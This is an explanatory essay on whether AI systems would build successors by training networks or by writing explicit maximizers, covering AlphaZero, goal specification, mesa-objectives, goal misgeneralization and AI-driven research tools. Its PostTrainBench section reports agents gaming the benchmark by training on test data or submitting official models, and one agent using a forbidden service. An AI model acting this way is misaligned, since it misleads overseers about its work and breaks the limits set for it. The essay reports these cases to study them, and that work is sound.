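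Some chess programs before AlphaZero had used neural networks, but these couldn't compete with programs that used faster handcrafted evaluations. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because conventional chess search takes the best move at every level, which passes the largest errors up to the top. If a hundred positions are equal and a network misjudges each by a random amount, picking the highest estimate produces a position that looks like a win. AlphaZero's search averages the estimates instead, so the errors tend to cancel out.

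People wrote AlphaZero's rules, search and goal, and training produced the network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. During play, the code still uses the written goal to score simulated lines that reach the end of the game. Most lines stop earlier, and the search then relies on the network's estimate of the outcome.

This makes the goal harder to edit than it looks. In the tiger puzzle, changing one number changed the program's behaviour at once. Suppose AlphaZero's owners decided to score a draw as −1, the same as a loss. The new score would apply only where the search reached the end of a game. Everywhere else the search would use the old v, which nobody can convert because a v of 0 might mean a certain draw, now worth −1, or an even chance of winning and losing, still worth 0. The owners would have to retrain the network.

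### The Bitter Lesson and an objection to it

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, concluded from cases like these that general methods that use computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, which makes adding knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and eventually a more general method using more computation outperforms it.

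His examples also come from outside games. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

Deep Blue is a less clear win for computation than Sutton suggests. He points to its massive search, but Campbell and colleagues credit several factors and say they spent the vast majority of their time between the two Kasparov matches on the evaluation function. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so the results of the two matches don't show which change mattered more.

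The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that learned systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network, and the standard network for images is built to assume that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also collect and label the data, and choose how to train. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out, and he wanted any comparison to count the total cost, including electricity.

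I think this is the best objection to Sutton's essay, because it corrects the picture of a machine learning from nothing.

AlphaZero partly supports this. Silver and colleagues matched the network's inputs to the layout of the board and gave the search perfect knowledge of the rules, and they acknowledge that Go suits this kind of network better than chess does. But some design choices mattered little. With a cruder representation of chess moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical. People still had to design the learning process, but they no longer needed to know much about chess.

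Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. An explicit maximizer is a kind of search, so a system that learned its beliefs and then searched for actions that served a written goal would follow his advice completely. His essay therefore argues against writing the beliefs by hand, but not against writing the goal.

### What the author of a maximizer has to write

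Someone who wants to write an explicit maximizer has to supply a goal and general competence, and nobody knows how to write general competence as code. Even competence at a single board game, a far simpler setting than an ordinary office, can be too hard to write by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from game records and later from self-play.

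Developers can train a system's abilities and hand-code only its goal, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. This works in chess because the rules define a win exactly, in terms of pieces and squares that the program already represents. Other goals are harder to define in code. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that a word like "happiness" needs a definition that ends in a programming language's own basic terms.

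Petersen argues that even "maximize paperclips" is very hard to program. The programmer must decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap when used, and clips in a computer simulation. Giving the machine a sample and telling it to make more like it doesn't help much, because the programmer then has to specify in what respect they should be alike.

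A learned model adds another difficulty. In the tiger puzzle, the program has a variable for which door hides the tiger because a programmer wrote one. Now suppose an AI has trained a network on video from an office, and the network summarizes each scene in 1,000 numbers and predicts how they will change after each action. The network was trained only to predict well, so none of the numbers has a label. Number 417 might go up when there is more metal on the desk, or it might track some mixture of the lighting and the clutter. The paperclip count might be spread over hundreds of the numbers. A utility function for this AI has to be a formula over the 1,000 numbers, and the programmer doesn't know which ones to use.

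Even a correct formula might stop working when the network changes. Reordering the network's internal variables and adjusting its connections to match would leave its predictions exactly the same, but variable 417 would then mean something else. A newly trained network could differ in much bigger ways. An AI that keeps improving its model of the world would therefore have to keep finding its goal again in the changed model.

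The programmer could look for paperclips in the model by using labelled examples. Say one combination of the variables, A, tracks the number of clips, and another, B, tracks the area of shiny metal in view. In the example scenes they always rise together:

| | Clips (A) | Shiny metal (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Example scene 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Example scene 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Example scene 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Plan: make 100 clips | 100 | 100 |
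| Plan: cover the desk in foil | 0 | 500 |

The formulas U = A, U = B and U = 0.5A + 0.5B all fit the examples perfectly. With U = A, the maximizer makes clips. With either of the others, it covers the desk in foil, which the mixed formula scores at 250, compared with 100 for the clips. The search makes the mistake worse because choosing the highest score favors options that the formula overrates. Picking the highest estimate misled the older chess programs for the same reason.

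Scoring the camera image directly has the same weakness. In Petersen's example, a machine learns to stare at photographs of paperclips. Bostrom's proposals have the AI learn its goal. In one, it considers many possible utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one. But someone still has to write the test for which one is right, and Petersen observes that this moves most of the problem to writing that test.

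Language models have made it easier to write a goal into a program than it looked in 2016. A program can now prompt a model in plain English for the number of paperclips in a scene and use the answer as its utility, and the model will usually classify similar objects, such as staples, sensibly. The goal then appears in the code only as a word. What counts as a paperclip depends on the model's trained weights, and a powerful search might still find scenes that the model miscounts.

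### Training on a reward and getting a different goal

If the goal is too hard to attach to a learned model, designers can train the whole system on a reward and hope that it picks up the goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why it might not. A trained network might itself search through possible plans and choose those that do well by some objective represented inside it. The paper calls this the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective, the training score that the programmers write. Training finds the mesa-objective, so the two may differ.

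The two can differ because objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same training score, which is also why a network could learn to seek the corner instead of the green square. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of mazes where all the doors are red, so a network could learn to reach either doors or red things.

A network that relies entirely on learned heuristics has no mesa-objective. But if training produces a network that searches, it has produced something like a maximizer without anyone writing one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a network's objective would be coherent. They call this assumption reasonable but say it needs more work, because it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

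*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning a goal that differed from the rewarded one. One demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places for the test, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

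The levels varied a great deal in training, but the coin was always in the same position. When the researchers randomized its position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin.

Later experiments support both findings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be on its way.

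Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent got a reward only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, pursuing what had been a means to the reward even though the spare keys were useless.

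Their agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward and helped train the actor. In CoinRun, the two learned different goals in place of reaching the coin. The actor learned to move right, while the critic also came to value a particular location. So one training run on one simple reward can give different parts of a system different goals.

These were small networks that learned a single game from scratch, and the experimenters had deliberately added the coincidence that misled them. The experiments show that the problem is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is in large language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing before reward training starts. That writing probably includes the idea of collecting coins. Large language models also train on far more complicated tasks, for which nobody has a list of the coincidences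 to remove.

### Human designers and AI designers

By 2022 human designers had good reasons to train networks. They couldn't write a generally competent program by hand, and learned systems had overtaken hand-written ones in games, speech and vision. A written goal was easy to use only where the program already had variables for the things the goal was about. But none of this showed that maximizers perform badly, since AlphaZero searched with a written goal and beat the best hand-written program.

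Some of these reasons depend on the limits of human programmers. Deep Blue's team had 15 months between its matches with Kasparov and raised the number of features from about 6,400 to just over 8,000. An AI that programs well could write and test far more in that time. AI systems already write reward code, and AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, used a program to search for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations.

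Other reasons would apply to any designer. Sutton holds that the world is endlessly complex, and if so, code that captured it would be enormous no matter who wrote it. A written program would also have to compete with networks that improve as computation gets cheaper.

Sutton contrasts researchers' time with computation, but an AI's own thinking is computation too. An AI could instead use the 45,000 chip-hours that went into AlphaZero's self-play to reason about chess and write an evaluation function. The better use of the chips depends on how good the AI is at each, and Sutton's examples can't settle that because they all come from human researchers.

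An AI might also be better than people at working out what a network's variables mean. If it could find the ones that track paperclips, and find them again after each round of training, it could attach a written goal to a learned model of the world. Much like AlphaZero, the resulting system would combine a written goal with learned judgement, but it could act outside a board game.

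## 2016–2026: what AI systems do when they work on better AI

AI systems have helped build other AI systems for about ten years. Early ones chose settings in a network's design. Later ones wrote reward code, training examples and training programs, and by 2026 research agents were planning and running experiments for hours at a time. Nearly all of this work went into training networks. But people picked almost all of the tasks, so this record doesn't show that an AI would choose to train its own successor.

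### Networks that design networks

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Experts used to find good architectures by trial and error. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network, the controller, to design others.

The controller wrote each design as a list of choices from a menu, such as how many filters a layer should have and how big they should be. (A filter is a small set of weights that scans an image for one kind of pattern.) An ordinary program built the network on the list, trained it on a collection of tiny photographs and measured its accuracy on photographs it hadn't seen. The controller then received a reward R that rose with the accuracy, and its own weights θ changed by the rule

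θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × ∂ log P(design)/∂θ

Here η is the step size, b is the average of recent rewards and P(design) is the probability that the controller assigned to that list of choices. If recent designs have averaged 0.90 and a new one earns 0.93, then R − b is 0.03 and the update makes the same choices a little more likely. If the new design earns 0.85, the update makes its choices less likely.

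Zoph and Le's system trained 12,800 network designs, using up to 800 graphics chips at once. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design. In 2017 a Google team used the same photographs to search for a small building block, then stacked copies of it into a larger network that beat the best human designs on ImageNet, a much harder set of images.

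The controller could only combine items from a menu that people had written. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed in 2019 that picking designs at random from such menus competed strongly with cleverer search methods, so a good deal of the success probably came from how people chose the menu. The controller also had no influence over what the finished network was for.

### Eureka and AI-written reward code

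Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues at Nvidia and several American universities published Eureka in October 2023. It gave an AI more influence over training by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write the reward functions used to train simulated robots.

Reward functions for robots are hard to write because a robot rewarded only for success often learns nothing. A simulated hand that moves at random will never spin a pen, so it gets zero reward every time and training has nothing to reinforce. Engineers add rewards for partial progress, such as keeping the pen near the fingers or turning it slightly, and must guess how much each should count.

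Eureka took over the guessing in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulator, with the original reward code removed.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate controller network on each candidate.
4. A program measures how well each controller does the task, using a measure of success that people wrote.
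5. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, along with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 more.

GPT-4 used the record in the last step to see which parts of the reward had an effect. If the reward for keeping the pen near the fingers stayed flat throughout training, the network wasn't learning from it, and GPT-4 could rescale that part or drop it. After five rounds, Eureka kept the best of the 80 candidates. On 83% of the 29 tasks, its rewards beat those that human experts had written.

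Eureka takes the mixed route, and it is weaker evidence about the written-goal route than it looks. Step 4 throws out any reward function that trains a bad controller, so a reward function only has to work as a training signal for one learning method, and it could still be a terrible goal. For example, a maximizer whose utility function gave points for holding the pen close might do best by gripping it forever. People wrote Eureka's measure of success, which was the nearest thing it had to a goal.

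### Training data and graders

Language models also write training examples. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, 175 tasks written by people and had it write more in the same style. Removing near-duplicates left about 52,000 instructions, and GPT-3 followed instructions much better after training on them. A few months later, a Stanford team paid less than $500 to have a newer OpenAI model write a similar number of examples, then trained a much smaller model from Meta on them. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and the student model can learn more from the examples than the skill they were meant to teach.

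Models also took over some of the grading. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers and pick the less harmful one according to a principle written in English. People still judged which answers were more helpful. The researchers used the model's picks to train a second network, called a preference model, to score individual answers. They then used those scores as the reward for training the final model.

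The preference model resembles the summaries case in which the maker first fits a single scale to its own choices. Even if the language model picked A over B, B over C and C over A, the preference model's scores could not form such a cycle. The principles are a kind of written goal, but a network interprets them and the final model never uses them as a formula.

### How a research agent works

In the systems so far, people wrote the loop and an AI filled in one step. A research agent runs much more of the loop itself. It has two parts, a language model and a scaffold, which is the ordinary program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, describe how the two work together:

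1. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a plan or a comment and requests a tool, for example to edit a file, run a command or search the web.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the model's text and carries it out.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step.

When the record gets too long for the model to read, the scaffold compresses it.

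*PostTrainBench* tests how well AI systems do post-training, the stage that turns a raw network, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant. In one run that Rank and colleagues trace, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, to make a small raw model from Google better at HumanEval, a test in which a model completes Python functions from their descriptions.

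The agent first wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked the clock and tried the raw model on 20 problems. The model solved none of them. The agent then searched the web for a public set of coding examples and wrote a training script. The rules forbade training on the test itself, so the script discarded any example that defined a function whose name was on a list of more than 70 from the test.

The agent's first training run, on 203,178 examples, timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. Testing the trained model produced an error, which the agent traced to a missing settings file. After the agent downloaded the file, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on up to 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The whole attempt took 104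 turns and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees.

The agent did what a junior engineer might do, including the mistake. It could have estimated the length of the first run after a few minutes, but it didn't, and it lost more than half its time as a result. It also recovered from the mistake and fixed an unfamiliar error without help.

Before the agent started, Rank and colleagues had chosen which network it would improve, which test would measure the improvement and how long it could work. They also supplied the testing program, which loads a network's weights from a folder.

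Compressing the record can also remove important information. According to Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *PostTrainBench* website (2026), GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About seven hours in, after several failed training runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see.

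### How well agents train models

Each agent in *PostTrainBench* gets four small raw models and seven tests, which make 28 model-and-test pairs. It starts with no training data or code, and it can use any training method. It may not train on the test data, swap in a different model or change the test. A language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the raw model's score.

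The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (official score − raw score)

where the official score belongs to the version of the model that its developer post-trained and released. Official post-training adds 83.5 points on function calling, in which a model must produce an exact command for another program, and 27.7 points on graduate-level science questions. A point gained in science therefore counts about three times as much.

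The table gives average scores across the four models. Rank and colleagues tested the raw models both in the benchmark's fixed format and with a plain prompt that included a few worked examples.

| | Raw models, fixed format | Raw models, prompted with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
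| Coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average, all seven tests | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any agent in the paper, about a third of the way from the raw models' scores to those of the official ones. Progress was quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9.

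But more than half of the improvement is possible without any training, because showing the raw models a few examples raises their overall average to 18.1. Without examples, they do badly partly because they don't follow the fixed format. They score 8.5% on the science questions, where random guessing would give 25%. Most of the best agent's remaining lead comes from function calling. Without that test, and with the other six reweighted, the best agent and the prompted raw models both average about 19. These agents could clearly teach a model a narrow skill with an exact format, but the evidence that they could make a model generally more capable is much weaker.

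In a few narrow cases, agents trained models that beat the developers' official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's models to 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google was trying to build a general assistant and the agent only had to do well on one test, so this doesn't show that the agent was the better engineer.

The agents sometimes cheated. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the science test as training data and repeated it ten times. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model after all its own attempts at training that model had produced garbage. Opus 4.6, the strongest agent in the paper, was flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs.

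Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a simpler setup called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives an agent one file of code that trains a small language model. The agent edits the file, trains for five minutes and keeps the change if the model's error on unseen text goes down. Otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else. Karpathy reported that the agent found about 20 useful changes in two days. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

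Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that agents can do well on existing benchmarks using only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Their benchmark has six tasks in which agents must design and run reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to train a model on its own attempts.

In *PostTrainBench*, agents could choose any training method, but they all defaulted to supervised fine-tuning, the most familiar one, and spent their effort on choosing data and adjusting settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning on a third of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 used it on 3%.

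### What the developers report

Benchmarks use small models and short deadlines, so the companies' own figures are a better guide to work on the most capable AI, though they are harder to check. For example, the 80% figure for Claude's share of merged code depends on Anthropic's own records of which lines Claude wrote. Before February 2025, that share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by about 3x on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

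The 52x speedup does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. How much a model can speed up code depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and the code for an expensive training run does not have that much room for improvement. Anthropic says that the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute number.

In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they recovered:

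(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score is the share of the gap recovered between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The AI agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

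Skill at choosing the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had then gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session had turned out judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

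In September 2026 Anthropic started to publish a broader measure, which uses a scale from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

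According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

Under this definition, a person still gives the prompt when Claude "leads," so Claude is not in charge. At AL5 the AI would identify the problem and work out what to do about it, so the choice between training a successor and hand-coding one would belong at that level.

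OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long agents ran, rather than how much useful work they did. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

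OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into the six phases that Epoch AI uses to describe AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every phase grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share may understate planning's importance, since "train a bigger model" takes far fewer words than the code to do it. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

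### How much faster research has become

Anthropic, whose AI writes most of its code, said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This seems at odds with a March poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought even then that the true figure was somewhat lower.

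Amdahl's law, a rule about computer speed that Anthropic applies to its own work, explains why speeding up one part of a project a lot can speed up the whole only a little. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 60 + 4 = 64 hours, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, a speed-up of less than 1.7 times. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the code.

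METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey behind the argument was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. So staff surveys can't show whether AI has sped up research dramatically.

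*PostTrainBench* provides some outside evidence about the quality of AI agents' work. Rank and colleagues' agents did all of the engineering, but the best averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official models. Part of the gap comes from computing power, because official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours and each agent had ten. The result is consistent with Anthropic's view that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals.

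### The contributions by route

Research agents sometimes work on things other than a model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own scaffold, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes and tests algorithms, including some that speed up training. The table sorts the contributions by what the AI produced.

| What the AI produced | Example | What acts in the end | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
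| Architecture | Zoph and Le's controller (2016) | A trained network | Training |
| Training data | *Self-Instruct* (2022) | A trained network | Training |
| Grades | *Constitutional AI* (2022) | A trained network | Training |
| Training code | Autoresearch, Anthropic's speed test | A trained network | Training |
| Reward code | Eureka (2023) | A trained network | Mixed |
| Scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A network inside a rewritten program | Mixed |
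| Explicit goal program | POMDP Coder (2025) | A planner that uses the written goal | Written-goal |

Only the last row ends with a system that consults a written goal when it acts, and it is also the only row unrelated to building a general AI system. POMDP Coder's programs handle small, well-defined tasks. The table covers AI systems' output in notable projects, so it can't be used to calculate what percentage of the work followed each route, but almost any count would put most of it on the training route.

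### Whether the AI chose to train

In this record, AI systems train networks when they build AI, and they are getting better at it. That doesn't show whether a future AI would choose to train its successor, because people chose the tasks. Anthropic's engineers work on a codebase for training networks, so the company's agents write code for training networks.

The most recent example has the same problem, even though it gave the AI a lot of freedom. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its current environment. The AI did so from this single prompt, with no real detail on how to proceed. When Conitzer then asked it to improve the small model, it tried and evaluated many kinds of changes, apparently with some success.

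Conitzer doesn't claim that the resulting model was good, and he notes that the trial mostly shows that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps. But the prompt already specified training a model, so the AI chose the model's size, data and settings without having to consider whether a trained model was the right thing to build.

The researchers who built POMDP Coder and the game-playing programs told their language models to write programs, so those experiments don't show that an AI would choose to write a successor either.

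The trend does support a narrower prediction that if companies still choose what their agents work on when an AI first builds a successor, the successor will very likely be a trained network. Companies know how to build and sell trained networks, and the AI's own preference wouldn't matter much. Forecasts that assume training are reasonable while companies set the research agenda, but less reliable if an AI sets it.

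An AI's skills are also some indirect evidence of how it would build a successor. An AI that is excellent at training networks but has little practice writing maximizers has a reason to prefer training. However, today's agents get much of their practice from tasks that people chose, so different tasks, or enough general programming skill, could change which route looks better.

### What a test of free choice would need

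An experiment could measure the choice directly by having an agent build its own replacement. The replacement would run a simulated warehouse for a year, deciding each day what to order without knowing exactly what customers will want. The instructions would describe the job and how the replacement will be scored, but avoid words like "train", "model" and "program". The agent would get a fixed budget of computing time and could submit anything that runs, including a file of weights, an explicit maximizer or some combination.

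The experimenters would also need two comparison groups of agents, one that has to train a network and one that has to write a program with an explicit goal. Without them, the free agents' choices would be hard to interpret. Suppose the free agents train a network in 18 of 20 runs. If the trained replacements in the comparison groups earn an average of $80,000 and the written ones earn $50,000, the free agents may have good judgement. If the figures are reversed, the agents are probably following habit.

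Language models may well choose to train neural networks out of habit, because they have read a huge amount about doing so. A choice copied from the machine learning literature reflects the preferences of the people who wrote it, and there is no particular reason to expect a much more capable AI to share them. Repeating the experiment with successive models would help, since a preference that moves towards whatever works best would be better evidence of what a more capable AI would choose than one that stays the same.

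The job would also have to vary. Profit at a warehouse is easy to write as a formula, which favours a hand-coded goal, but answering customers' complaints well is much harder to put into one. An agent that wrote a maximizer for the warehouse and trained a network for the complaints would be responding to how easy each goal was to state. That would suggest that a successor with broad, vague aims would be a trained network.

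None of the benchmarks above is a test like this. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent must submit a trained network. MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, comes a little closer. It uses 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle and scores only a file of predictions, so an agent could write its rules by hand instead of training anything. But the competitions come with training data, mostly involve labelling things correctly, and don't require planning, so an agent would have little reason to build an explicit maximizer.

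## 2020–2026: programs written by AI in place of trained networks

Most AI systems built by AI so far are trained networks, because that is what people asked for. In some projects people asked for a program instead, and a few of the resulting programs do work that would otherwise need a network or a human expert. These few programs are the best evidence that an AI could build a successor without training a network.

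### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested in *AutoML-Zero* whether a computer could discover machine learning starting from empty programs. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that turned an example into a prediction, and one that could change the memory once the correct answer was available. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by high school. The list excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

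The search didn't use a language model. It kept a population of programs and repeated these steps:

1. Delete the oldest program.
2. Pick about ten programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Usually make a random change to the copy, such as adding an instruction, removing one or altering what an instruction reads.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method. The search made up for this by testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core.

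An experiment by Real and colleagues is directly relevant to the choice between writing a successor and training one. They generated data with a small neural network of 72 weights, called the teacher, and searched for programs that predicted its output. When all the data came from one teacher, the search produced the teacher's exact formula, with the weights written in as constants. When the data came from many teachers with different weights, such as 100, constants no longer worked. The search then produced a program that learned the weights from examples using backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network.

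Real and colleagues made the search much easier in this experiment by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program. They dropped these restrictions in a larger experiment, in which programs had to tell apart pairs of categories in tiny photographs. The best program classified 84.06% of new photographs correctly, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network that people had designed. It also learned its weights from gradients, with refinements such as adding noise to the inputs.

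The setup favoured learning, since every candidate could use thousands of labelled examples before its test. Still, the contrast between one teacher and a hundred probably holds more widely. A program can store the answer to one fixed problem. Storing the answers for 100 teachers would take 7,200 constants, and the program would still fail on a new one. A program that learns can handle a new teacher without new code.

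### FunSearch

FunSearch replaced random changes with suggestions from a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which *Nature* published in December 2023. The language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, which an ordinary program then runs and scores. Google DeepMind (2023) explained that the method builds only on the language model's best ideas because language models often produce false information. A bad suggestion gets a low score and wastes little more than the time it takes to test.

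FunSearch looks for a program that generates a solution, rather than for the solution itself. It was applied to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Every coordinate in the grid is 0, 1 or 2, and lines that leave one side come back in on the other. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest set has four. In eight dimensions it has 6,561 points, and a short program that picks points by a rule is much easier to improve than a long list of points. FunSearch found larger cap sets than mathematicians had known of.

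It also found better rules for online bin packing, in which each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives. A common rule is to use the fullest bin that has room. Suppose one bin has 4 units of space left, another has 5, and an item of size 3 arrives. The common rule puts it in the first bin and leaves 1 unit, which may be too small for any later item. If items of size 2 are common, the second bin is a better choice because it leaves exactly 2 units.

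Like the rule for walking to the green square in the grid, an AI-written packing rule isn't an explicit maximizer. The aim of using few bins exists only in the scoring program, and the finished rule runs without that program. An AI can therefore build something without a written goal even when it doesn't train a network.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on whole codebases, while FunSearch worked on single functions. The user states the problem in plain language and provides a simple starting program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). The user usually also supplies the evaluator that scores each candidate, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A fast Gemini model then proposes many changes to the better programs, a more powerful Gemini model proposes fewer but deeper ones, and the best results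 go into the next round.

The language models don't change during this process. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to a problem about grids of zeros and ones, and notes that the search needs no training on that problem.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a test of the AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

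AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that it runs on. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Making an operation 23% faster saves about 19% of the time it takes (1 − 1/1.23), so if that saving was 1% of the total, the operation took up only about 5% of training. Even if AlphaEvolve could make it instantaneous, training time would fall by only about another 4%. This is a case of an AI improving the process that produces its successors, but the gains will compound only if it keeps finding new things to speed up.

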